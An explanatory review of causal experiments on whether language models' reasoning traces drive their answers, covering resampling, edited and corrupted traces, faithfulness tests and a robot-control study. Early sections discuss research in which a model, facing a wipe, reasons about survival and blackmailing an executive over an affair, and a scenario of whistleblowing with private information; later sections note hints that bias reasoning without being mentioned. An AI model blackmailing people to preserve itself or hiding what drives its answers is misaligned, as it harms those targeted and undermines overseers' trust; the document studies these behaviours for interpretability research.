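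This basic measure gave all types of sentence roughly the same importance, partly because a model often restates a removed idea a few sentences later. The researchers therefore also counted how many times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing, and called this count the sentence's *resilience*. After each resampling, they looked for the closest match to the original sentence in the new text and, if it was close enough, resampled again from there. A second importance measure used only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appeared at any later point.

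Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance on the second measure was about 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that laid out a plan scored higher. *Thought Branches* concludes that the statements about survival had little influence on the decision to blackmail, but it limits this null result to the written text and leaves open what happens in the models' internal states. The high scores for planning sentences need some caution. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten Johnson will rarely end in a threat, so keeping only such continuations selects partly on the outcome.

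The same method can spread its samples over many traces. In a hiring task, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version of eight CVs, continued each trace once from every sentence, and averaged the effects of similar sentences. For one CV, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the probability of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" had a tiny effect of its own because the earlier reasoning had settled the decision, though it came before a no 99% of the time and someone who only read the transcripts would have ranked it among the most important sentences.

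### Resampled edits against handwritten ones

*Thought Branches* also compared sources of replacement text, using the blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario in which the model might expose private information. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the behaviour by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, considering consequences, proposing an alternative, pausing or questioning the approach. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from another model's traces, and some came from the same model in a different context. Others came from resampling, in which the model wrote a batch of possible next sentences at the chosen point and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

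The effects of the handwritten and borrowed sentences clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing blackmail or whistleblowing by as much as 100% for some targets. The researchers inserted sentences at the five most important positions in each trace, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

The text right after each insertion shows a smaller gap:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
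|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but carried on as before. Handwritten sentences usually changed the plan briefly, but they barely changed how often the model ended up blackmailing. The new plan can also be worse. In one example, the model was considering the passcode needed for the wipe when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to Johnson's affair as a weakness.

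The advantage of resampling is less clear in mathematics. On problems from the MATH benchmark, resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. The average effect of the resampled sentences was still slightly larger (3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale). *Thought Branches* suggests that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. A sentence like "check the sign" makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation, but a moral objection may seem out of place in the middle of sorting email.

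### Ignored and repaired edits

A handwritten or borrowed sentence may have little effect if it conflicts with the prompt and the earlier reasoning steps. In one of the blackmail traces, the researchers took the sentence "But I'm not sure" from another model and inserted it after a sentence about the passcode, and the model went on to answering emails.

Reasoning models also correct errors inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine into a solution about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem and set up the correct equation. It could do this because it still had access to the prompt, which the causal graph represents as a direct arrow from prompt to later text. An unchanged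 answer after such an edit is therefore not evidence that the model ignores its reasoning, because the model may have noticed the error and corrected it.

Von Recum and colleagues tested this on nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They edited each reasoning trace in seven ways, at points 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through. In two benign edits, another model continued the reasoning correctly for one step or paraphrased everything up to that point. Two edits added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Three adversarial edits added a wrong step, an invented fact, or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. The researchers then deleted the later steps and had the original model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a case if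 at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

Most models recovered in nearly all cases. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps with some reasoning between them. But these results come only from problems that every model had solved without interference, which makes recovery easier. A wrong step might do more harm on problems at the limit of a model's ability.

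In unedited traces, the models expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning in about 15% of sentences. This share rose sharply after most edits, especially noise and adversarial text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. To test whether doubt helps models recover, the researchers added the word "Wait" after the edit on the logic problems. When the edit was an unrelated opening 10% of the way through the trace, this raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points. For the other edits, the increase was at most about 3 points, so prompting doubt seems to help mainly when the model might otherwise continue on the wrong topic.

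Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though the researchers compared 100 paraphrases with their originals to check that the meaning was the same. It also removed expressions of doubt, leaving them in only 6.8% of sentences, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of its sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are sensitive to style. However, the paraphrase replaced the whole trace up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed or added a single step, so some of its larger effect could come from the amount of text it replaced.

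Recovery can also lengthen the reasoning. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the average trace by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on seven of the nine models, shortening their traces by 22% to 62%. An experimenter who records only the final answer would miss both effects.

### Does resampling change too much?

When a resampled sentence changes the outcome, it may be hard to tell why, because the new sentence can differ from the original in meaning, length, tone and factual content, and all the text after it is new as well. These differences also complicate the comparison with handwritten edits. In the blackmail scenario, one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", replied to the specific idea just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. The resampled sentence might have worked better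 because it was more specific, rather than because the model wrote it.

Nikankin and colleagues raise a related objection to all replacements. If an experimenter replaces many steps, the process that writes the new text may introduce other differences, and she then can't attribute the result to the steps she targeted. They delete steps instead, both for this reason and because writing good replacements requires a capable model.

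Resampling has a reasonable defense against both versions of the objection. It compares what the model wrote with what it would otherwise have written at that point, and those alternatives naturally differ in several ways at once. If the question is whether this turn in the reasoning mattered, the whole difference is the right thing to measure. Averaging over 100 continuations also evens out features unrelated to the sentence's meaning, though it can't remove features that always accompany that meaning.

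Deleting steps also shortens the trace, breaks connections between sentences and may produce a text that the model would rarely write. To limit this last risk, Nikankin and colleagues require the remaining steps to be *attainable*. They measure how probable the shortened trace is under the model, on a scale where the full trace scores 1 and a bare answer straight after the problem scores 0, and accept only traces that score at least 0.8.

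The reply is weaker when the experimenter wants to know which feature of a step mattered. To find out whether the model used the number 14, she should change the 14 and leave everything else alone. She can also combine the two methods by selecting resampled sentences that differ from the original in only one respect, if the model produces enough of them. The number of runs grows quickly, since 100 continuations from every sentence of a 100-sentence trace already require 10,000. *Thought Branches* also had an agent with access to the model's token probabilities write the insertions, but these still worked less well than resampled sentences.

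### When several steps carry the same content

Nikankin and colleagues report that changing a single reasoning step often produces no measurable difference, so they remove groups of steps instead. A likely reason is redundancy. If a model works out that a triangle has an area of 6 and repeats the figure two sentences later, it can take the number from either sentence if the other is missing. But editing a step that the model never used would also have no effect, so a single-step edit can't distinguish redundant steps from unused ones.

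Their experiments with groups of steps offer some indirect evidence of redundancy. They studied five models on mathematics problems that the models almost never solved without reasoning, so the prompt alone could not replace the trace. They cut each trace off at the first point where it was sufficient for the correct answer, then removed steps one by one as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. When they used the model's internal signals to choose which steps to remove first, 18% to 31% of the steps remained on average.

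The order affected how many steps remained. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one set of problems, 27% of steps remained when the order was based on internal signals, 29% when it was random, and 41% when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the steps and ranked them. If each trace had one fixed set of necessary steps, every order should have left about the same share. The differences suggest that many traces contain several sets of steps that are each enough to reach the answer, although with five attempts per test, some of the variation may be due to chance.

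Single steps can also have small effects because an influence is spread across many steps. *Thought Branches* took traces that a DeepSeek model had written for 40 questions with a misleading hint, and moved progressively longer openings of them to a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without jumping at any one sentence. In such a trace, each step may add a little, even if none repeats another, so editing any one of them would change little.

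### The true-thinking score

Zhao and colleagues deal with redundancy by altering the earlier steps as well. Their *true-thinking score* uses four conditions, like the crossed design, but varies the step under study instead of the trace, and the steps before it instead of the prompt. The outcome is the model's confidence in y*, the answer it gives after the complete original trace, correct or not.

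With the earlier steps intact, the researchers compare the original step with its corrupted version:

necessity effect = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step corrupted)

They then corrupt the numbers in all the earlier steps and make the same comparison:

sufficiency effect = P(y* | earlier steps corrupted, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps corrupted, step corrupted)

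The score is the average size of the two effects:

true-thinking score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

A step that repeats an earlier result will have a necessity effect near zero, because the model can still get the number from the earlier text. But its sufficiency effect can be large, because the step may be the only source of the right number when the earlier ones are wrong. Altering only the step would therefore make it look unimportant.

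Taking absolute values counts harmful steps as well as helpful ones, but the average hides how the step and its predecessors interact. Three quite different patterns all give a score of 0.5:

| Pattern | Both intact | Only step corrupted | Only earlier steps corrupted | Both corrupted | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
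| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate contributions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The necessity effect minus the sufficiency effect is the interaction from the crossed design, and it does distinguish the three patterns, with values of −1, 1 and 0. An experimenter who has run the four conditions already has this number and should report it next to the score.

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. They call a step decorative if it has little causal effect on the answer, meaning a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When a 7-billion-parameter model solved problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored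 above 0.3.

Even steps that look like careful checking could be decorative. In one trace, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Corrupting the check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

The researchers also tested the scores by deleting steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps preserved most of its accuracy on MATH, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces shortened this way. Its average reasoning length on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a one-third reduction, although the paper reports it as 66%.

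These results support the claim that many steps are dispensable for the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model did its real thinking elsewhere, because the question stays intact in all four conditions. If a strong model can solve an easy problem from the question alone, every step will score close to zero, even if the model would have relied on the trace for a harder or incomplete question. Detecting this redundancy between prompt and trace requires editing the prompt. In addition, the researchers corrupt only numbers in the earlier steps, so a result that the model also expressed in words remains there.

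### Partial information decomposition

Information theory offers another way to describe overlap between steps. The *mutual information* between a step and the answer is the amount by which knowing the step reduces uncertainty about the answer. The unit is the bit, and learning the result of a fair coin flip gives one bit. Mutual information can measure how much two steps reveal about the answer together, but it doesn't show whether they reveal the same thing. *Partial information decomposition* splits the total into four parts, none of which can be negative. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, apply it to a step and everything before it:

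total information = redundant + unique to the earlier steps + unique to the current step + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Their example uses three coin flips. The first source gives the first flip, the second flip, and whether the third flip matches an extra coin. The second source gives the second flip and the extra coin. Together they reveal all three flips, which is three bits. The first flip is unique to the first source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic, because working it out requires both the comparison and the extra coin.

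The formal definition starts from unique information. Let A be the answer and X and Y the two sources:

unique information in X = the minimum of I(A; X | Y) over all joint distributions that preserve the true relation of A to X and of A to Y

Here I(A; X | Y) is the information that X adds about A once Y is known. The redundant part is the mutual information between A and X minus the unique information, and the synergistic part is the rest of the total. The same pair of steps can have both redundancy and synergy. The interaction in a crossed design is a single number, so two such tendencies could cancel out in it.

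Halder and colleagues use the parts to detect repetitive steps:

repetition index = redundant − η × max(unique to the current step, synergistic)

The constant η is at least 1, and a positive index marks the step as repetitive. To estimate the parts of the index, the researchers need many versions of the same trace. GPT-4o-mini writes up to 50 variants of each problem and its solution, changing the numbers but keeping the order of the steps. A small language model turns the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into embeddings, and an algorithm sorts each of these into ten groups. The researchers then count how often the groups occur together.

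On a benchmark with human-checked labels for redundant steps, the index was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a simple similarity measure and 48.4% for one based on information gain. Its accuracy is better but still modest. The estimates also rest on little data, since about 50 samples are spread over 1,000 possible combinations (ten groups for each of three variables). The number of repetitive steps correlated strongly with the length of the trace, at 0.73 to 0.95 on a set of school mathematics problems. Some correlation is expected because a longer trace has more steps that could count as repetitive.

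None of this shows what caused the model's answer. The numbers in the problem determine both the steps and the answer, so the two vary together even if the model never uses the steps. A final check containing the correct result will carry a lot of information about the answer, but corrupting it might change nothing, as with the check on cot x. GPT-4o-mini also writes the variants, so the measured relations describe the arithmetic of the solution and would be the same for any model that produced the same text. The decomposition can still identify pairs of steps that seem to carry the same content. To find out whether the answer depends on them, an experimenter has to alter both steps in the same run and have the model answer again.

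## Testing one link at a time

Two studies from 2023 introduced the designs that many later experiments follow. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, and found that the cues sometimes biased the model's reasoning without appearing in it. Because the model writes a new trace for each prompt, comparing answers with and without the cue measures the cue's total effect, but not how much of that effect passed through the trace.

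Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the prompt fixed and edited the trace. They cut it short, had a language model add a mistake, paraphrased it, or replaced it with dots. In their illustration, the model is asked for the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5. It gives the correct answer, 120, after a paraphrase, but answers 100 when the trace wrongly gives 100 or contains only dots. This design measures how changing the trace affects the answer under one prompt. Measuring how much of a prompt's influence passes through the trace would require a second prompt.

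The answers depended on the trace far more in some tasks than in others, and most on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the trace there because they could not solve these tasks well without it. Larger and more capable models had less faithful reasoning on most tasks, which fits this explanation.

*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about the study, accepts Turpin and colleagues' conclusion but argues that reasoning can be quite faithful for some combinations of task and model size. The two findings are compatible because a cue can bias the reasoning trace and the answer can still follow from that trace.

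Zaman and Srivastava apply the dots test to traces that don't mention a hint the model was given. They keep the hint in the prompt, replace the whole trace with a single "...", and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes. But because the hint is still there, the model may choose the hinted option again. The trace then counts as unfaithful even if it would have led the model to that option without the hint.

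### Two tests and four structures

Bao and colleagues test both links into the answer. They use "instruction" to mean only the task description, any examples and the phrasing, and they keep the question the same throughout.

To test the link from trace to answer, the researchers keep the instruction and replace the model's own trace. They use either a correct worked solution, available for four of the six tasks, or a corrupted version of the model's trace, with numbers replaced by random digits in mathematics tasks and the last third of the statements negated in logic tasks. To test the link from instruction to answer, they keep the trace and change the instruction. Either GPT-4 rewrites it for a different role, such as a chef who treats the problem as a recipe, or the researchers add "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong answer. They test these changes with the model's own trace and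 again with the correct one.

The outcome is accuracy, and *McNemar's test* decides whether a change in accuracy is significant. The test uses only the questions on which the model switched between right and wrong. If b right answers became wrong and c wrong answers became right, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above about 6.6 corresponds to the paper's threshold of p < 0.01. The two links then give four possible verdicts:

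| Trace affects answer | Instruction affects answer | Structure | Bao and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | causal chain | the model reasons its way to the answer |
| no | yes | common cause | the trace explains an answer the model already favours |
| yes | yes | full connection | a mixture of the two |
| no | no | isolation | the answer comes straight from the question, or from chance |

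They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 chat models on addition, multiplication, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and three sets of logic questions (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA). GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on three of these tasks illustrates how the verdicts arise:

| Task | Own trace | Correct trace | Corrupted trace | Own trace, wrong suggestion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
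| GSM8K | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.746 | causal chain |
| Addition | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.228 | common cause |
| ProofWriter | 0.520 | 0.777 | 0.427 | 0.503 | full connection |

Full connection was the most common verdict, with 10 of the 24 pairs of model and task. Common cause and isolation had 5 each. The causal chain had the other 4, all from the two GPT models. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo but did not have more causal chains.

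A separate check gives the verdicts some support. In six-digit addition, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a wrong trace and then a right answer in 64.8% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 74.4%, as one would expect if the models add the numbers without using the trace. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 96.2% of the time when it answered directly, but only 67.4% with a trace. Where the verdict was a causal chain, the trace and answer differed in correctness in at most 17.8% of cases.

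### Examples and post-training

Bao and colleagues also tested prompts that include worked examples. With two examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average trace effect rose from 0.208 to 0.251 and its average instruction effect fell from 0.122 to 0.059. They conclude that examples strengthen the causal structure. More examples didn't help further; with eight, the trace effect was 0.229 and the instruction effect was 0.065.

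The fall in the instruction effect comes entirely from addition, where it dropped from 0.408 to 0.104 with two examples. Averaged over the other five tasks, the effect rose from 0.037 to 0.046 with two examples and 0.064 with eight. On ProofWriter it more than doubled, from 0.081 to 0.181. The results therefore suggest that examples fixed a problem specific to addition, and are weak evidence for a general benefit.

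To study post-training, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version trained further with *direct preference optimization* (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Mistral-7B version | Trace effect | Instruction effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.204 | 0.111 | 0.313 |
| Fine-tuned on responses | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.300 |
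| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 0.138 | 0.066 | 0.275 |

Fine-tuning weakened the link from the trace and strengthened the link from the instruction, while DPO weakened both. Some of the decline in the trace effect reflects lower accuracy, because changing the trace can turn few right answers into wrong ones when a model is nearly always wrong already. On multiplication, the base model was right 17.6% of the time with its own trace, and the DPO version 1.0%.

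### Models with a separate thinking stage

Fu and colleagues deal with this problem by dividing each effect by the largest possible effect, so that a fall from 0.7 to 0 counts the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0. They extend the tests to reasoning models that generate a long section of thinking before writing out their worked steps. They test the thinking and the steps separately, replacing one with random content and keeping the other. If either has a significant effect, they count it as an effect of the trace.

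DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.0% of multiplication problems correctly. Its accuracy fell to 98.8% with randomised thinking, 98.2% with a suggested wrong answer, and 65.2% with randomised steps. Only the last drop was significant, so the result was classified as a causal chain.

Causal chains made up 63% of the verdicts for five reasoning models and 30% for five ordinary ones. Of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each had chains on five of six tasks, while three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) each had chains on three. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Their best comparison involves three 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The one trained mainly with such rewards had five chains, while the distilled one and the ordinary instruction-tuned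 one had three each. This difference of two verdicts out of six depends on where the significance threshold falls.

DeepSeek-R1's thinking never had a significant direct effect on the answer, but it may have influenced the answer through later steps. The test couldn't detect this because the researchers kept those steps in place when they randomised the thinking.

### When both tests find nothing

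Isolation is inferred from two null results, but redundancy can produce both. In the shop example, where either the note or the trace is enough, an experimenter who altered one at a time would infer isolation, although the answer depends entirely on the two together. A larger sample would not help, because both single effects really are zero. The experimenter needs to alter both at once, which reduces accuracy to 0. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues combine a corrupted trace with an altered instruction.

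Even that condition would miss some redundancy in their experiments because the question never changes. GPT-4 added six-digit numbers correctly 99.6% of the time without a reasoning trace, and corrupting its trace lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. It could get the answer from the question whatever the trace contained. An experimenter would have to remove or change the question as well to find out whether the trace could also have supplied the answer.

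A null result can also come from a small sample or from changes that cancel out. On FOLIO, which has only 204 questions, GPT-4 lost a net 10 right answers when its trace was corrupted. This was not significant, and with the other null results it led to a verdict of isolation. If 15 answers had become wrong and 5 had become right, McNemar's statistic would be 5.0, below the threshold. The same proportions in 600 questions, the size of the LogiQA sample, would give 14.7, and the verdict would change. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 9 right answers in 500 additions when a wrong answer was suggested, but almost no answers changed in the other direction. That was significant and the verdict was full connection, so a verdict is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

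Very low accuracy causes a similar problem. Llama2-7B got one multiplication in 500 right, so no edit could lower its accuracy noticeably, and the result was again isolation. Its answers may have changed a great deal from one wrong number to another, but the test doesn't detect such changes.

The result of an instruction test can also depend on which trace the experimenter holds fixed. Llama2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K was:

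| | Own trace | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0.552 | 0.908 |
| Wrong suggestion | 0.528 | 0.684 |

The wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when it precedes the model's own trace, which is not significant, and by 22.4 points when it precedes the correct trace. This 20-point difference is an interaction that an experimenter who tested only the model's own trace would miss. Bao and colleagues used both traces and found full connection, while Fu and colleagues used only the model's own trace and report isolation for the same model and task. The classification of GPT-4 on GSM8K changes from causal chain to isolation for a related reason. Corrupting its trace had no significant effect, and the only significant result came from supplying a correct trace, which Fu and colleagues don't do.

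The measured effect also depends on the choice of edit. When Bao and colleagues negated statements at the beginning or middle of a trace, the results barely changed. When they mixed up names or reordered the steps, the model usually ignored the edited reasoning and started new reasoning. They therefore chose edits that the model would follow. This is sensible for detecting a link, but the trace effects they measured don't show how models respond to errors in general.

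Despite these problems, single-link tests are useful. They take little compute, because the experimenter can reuse one saved trace per question and only has to generate a short answer for each condition. A clear positive result also establishes dependence at the values tested. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall from 0.742 to 0.018 on GSM8K shows that a corrupted trace can change its answers. Its fall from 0.782 to 0.228 on addition, with the trace unchanged, shows that the prompt can influence the answer directly. A missing arrow, however, does not prove that no influence exists. Bao and colleagues describe their structures as tendencies, and say that every model mixes reasoning and explaining to some extent.

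### Edited structures with the input in view

Free-form traces make it hard to know which answer should follow from an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer first marks each item of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the sum of the true items' weights. If the researchers flip an item, they know what the new grade should be. The student's answer stays in the prompt, so the model can also grade it directly.

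They tested twelve models with 2 to 235 billion parameters on four tasks. When a model's structure was wrong, they corrected it. When it was right, they introduced an error. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer matched the structure, averaged over the twelve models:

| Task | Structure | Before the edit | After the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
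| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims against tables (TabFact) | database query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | values of variables at each step | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the "before" and "both" columns, which they treat as a sign that the models appear consistent but ignore edits. That gap exaggerates the problem. A model can match both times only if it matched before the edit, so the "both" figure can never be higher than the "before" figure, and any inconsistency lowers it. The separate rates before and after the edit give a more mixed picture. Matching fell clearly in fact-checking and program prediction, hardly changed in grading, and rose in the table task.

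The largest fall was in program prediction. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own record of the program's variables in 74% of cases, but the edited record in only 17%. The program was still in the prompt, and a capable model can work out the output from it. Smaller models often matched the edited record at a higher rate, with Llama-3.1-70B at 47% and the 3-billion-parameter Falcon model at 41%.

The models also averaged 82% accuracy on the fact-checking task without any intermediate structure. In grading, their accuracy without a rubric was only 27%, and the stronger models followed edited rubrics in about 70% to 85% of cases. This fits Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that a model depends less on its trace when it can solve the task without one.

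Most models were more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected a mistake. So even if a model responds readily to misleading edits to its checklist, its answer may not change when someone corrects the checklist.

The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a stronger instruction to treat the structure as the ultimate truth when it conflicted with the input. This raised the share of cases that matched both before and after the edit from 52% to 63% in grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training with DPO on examples of following the edited structure raised the share to 73% in grading and left it at 29% in fact-checking.

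In another version, the model passed the structure to an external tool, which calculated the answer. The gap then fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the calculation, although they think the larger Qwen models bypassed the record in program prediction. Adding the tool can't fully separate these explanations, because it makes the answer depend on whatever structure the model passes on. The model only has to copy the edited structure and no longer has to choose between it and the input.

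### Blocking the direct route

An experimenter who wants the answer to depend on the trace can also change the model. CASE, the method by Wang and colleagues, does this through training and through a restriction on what the model can access when it answers. The training data starts with ordinary examples of a question, a trace and an answer. Three further sets alter one part at a time:

- the same question with a trace that argues for a different answer, and that answer as the target
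- a question with a misleading cue, but the original trace and answer
- no question at all, with the original trace and answer

On these three sets, the model learns only to produce the answer, so it doesn't learn to write the misleading traces. When it later answers a real question, a mask blocks attention from the answer tokens to the question tokens. The model can still attend to the question while it writes the trace.

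Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their overall score combines the dots test, a truncation test, and the effects of swapping in a trace for another answer and of changing the question while keeping the trace. CASE had the highest score in all twelve combinations of model and question set, and on average it scored 37% above the best competing method in each. Its mean accuracy was 74.88%, against 74.80% for the most accurate competitors.

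The direct route stays partly open because the answer options remain visible in multiple-choice tasks, as does the statement the model has to judge in StrategyQA, a true-or-false task. On StrategyQA, changing the question while keeping the trace altered 48.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with CASE and 38.2% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 36.6% and 19.8%. The visible statement allows some direct influence, but it doesn't explain why that influence was greater with CASE. The trace's hidden states can also carry information from the question, and the mask doesn't remove it.

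Wang and colleagues also applied the mask to Llama-3.1-8B without the extra training. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the results amount to a rough version of the missing condition:

| | Trace intact | Trace replaced by dots |
|---|---|---|
| Question visible | 92.2% correct | 4.2% of answers change |
| Question masked | 93.4% correct | 61.0% of answers change |

Masking the question while keeping the trace did not reduce accuracy, and replacing the trace while keeping the question changed few answers. Doing both changed most answers. In many cases, then, either the question or the trace was enough to produce the answer, so an experimenter who altered only one would have found almost no effect.

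## Changing prompt and reasoning together

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) altered the prompt and the reasoning trace of DeepThinkVLA, separately and together. This 2.9-billion-parameter model controls a simulated robot arm. It receives a camera image and a written instruction, writes a few sentences of reasoning, and then produces a block of ten actions. It repeats this every ten simulation steps, with a new image and a new trace. The outcome is whether the robot completes the task, which a program checks from the simulator's state.

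The prompt here consists of an image and an instruction, and the researchers altered only the instruction. They therefore needed tasks that the model can't work out from the image, and chose LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in the same scene, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the plate. In the other three task sets of the LIBERO benchmark, more of the goal is clear from the scene. In earlier runs, altering the trace had lowered success by 19.3 percentage points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. An image that shows what to do is another source of redundancy and can hide the effect of the text.

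### Swapping object names

A program alters a text by replacing any of 29 object names with another name from the list, using the same replacement at every occurrence and leaving every other word unchanged. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", and a trace about the stove and its knob would then be about the cream cheese box and its knob. This edit works on both a one-sentence instruction and a longer trace, unlike alternatives such as reordering sentences.

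| Condition | Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | intact | written from the intact instruction | 97.3% |
| B | intact | written from the intact instruction, then names swapped | 76.5% |
| D | names swapped | written from the intact instruction, then inserted | 59.3% |
| C | names swapped | written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |

Each condition has 600 episodes, with 20 episodes per task for each of ten tasks and three random seeds, which set the starting positions. For condition D, the researchers ran the model twice at every step. The first run used the intact instruction, and they kept only its trace. The second run combined that trace with the swapped instruction and produced the actions the robot carried out. The intact instruction could therefore influence the robot only through the trace.

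### The rescue and the failed prediction

Conditions C and D have the same swapped instruction and the same starting positions, and differ only in the trace and how the model receives it. Success was 47.8 points higher in D. Trinh and colleagues pre-registered this comparison before running condition D, and treated each task as one observation. All ten tasks improved, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. If the trace made no difference, each task would be equally likely to go up or down, and the chance of all ten going up would be 1 in 1,024 (p ≈ 0.001). The 95% interval for the average improvement is 31.7 to 63.8 points.

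They had also predicted how far success in D would fall short of the intact runs. They hypothesized that the model learns which object to act on from the trace rather than the instruction, so a correct trace should restore nearly all the lost success and leave a shortfall of 5 to 15 points. The actual shortfall was 38.0 points, which falsified the prediction. Without the prediction, a rescue of 47.8 points in which every task improved could easily have been mistaken for proof that success depends almost entirely on the trace.

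Altering the instruction alone did more damage than altering the trace alone (38.0 points against 20.8), contrary to what the same hypothesis implied. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, because they had calculated beforehand that ten tasks gave them only a 39% chance of detecting the difference they expected.

### Adding up the losses

Trinh and colleagues compare their conditions in pairs and don't calculate an interaction. The calculations below are not theirs, but use their published rates.

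A quick way to read any table with four conditions is to add the two losses from single edits and compare the sum with the loss from making both edits. Here the single losses are 20.8 and 38.0 points, which sum to 58.8. The joint loss is 97.3 − 11.5 = 85.8. The sum falls 27.0 points short, so the two texts overlap: one of them can partly make up for damage to the other. This difference is the interaction, and the other components follow from the same four numbers:

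| Component | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (restore only the instruction) | 76.5 − 11.5 | 65.0 |
| Pure indirect effect (restore only the trace) | 59.3 − 11.5 | 47.8 |
| Interaction | 97.3 + 11.5 − 76.5 − 59.3 | −27.0 |
| Total effect | 97.3 − 11.5 | 85.8 |

The rescue is the pure indirect effect, or 56% of the total. Altering only the trace in the intact runs would produce a loss of 20.8 points, or 24% of the total. The interaction between instruction and trace accounts for the difference between these two shares. The instruction's effect is 17.2 points larger than the trace's, whether the experimenter damages the intact runs or repairs the altered ones.

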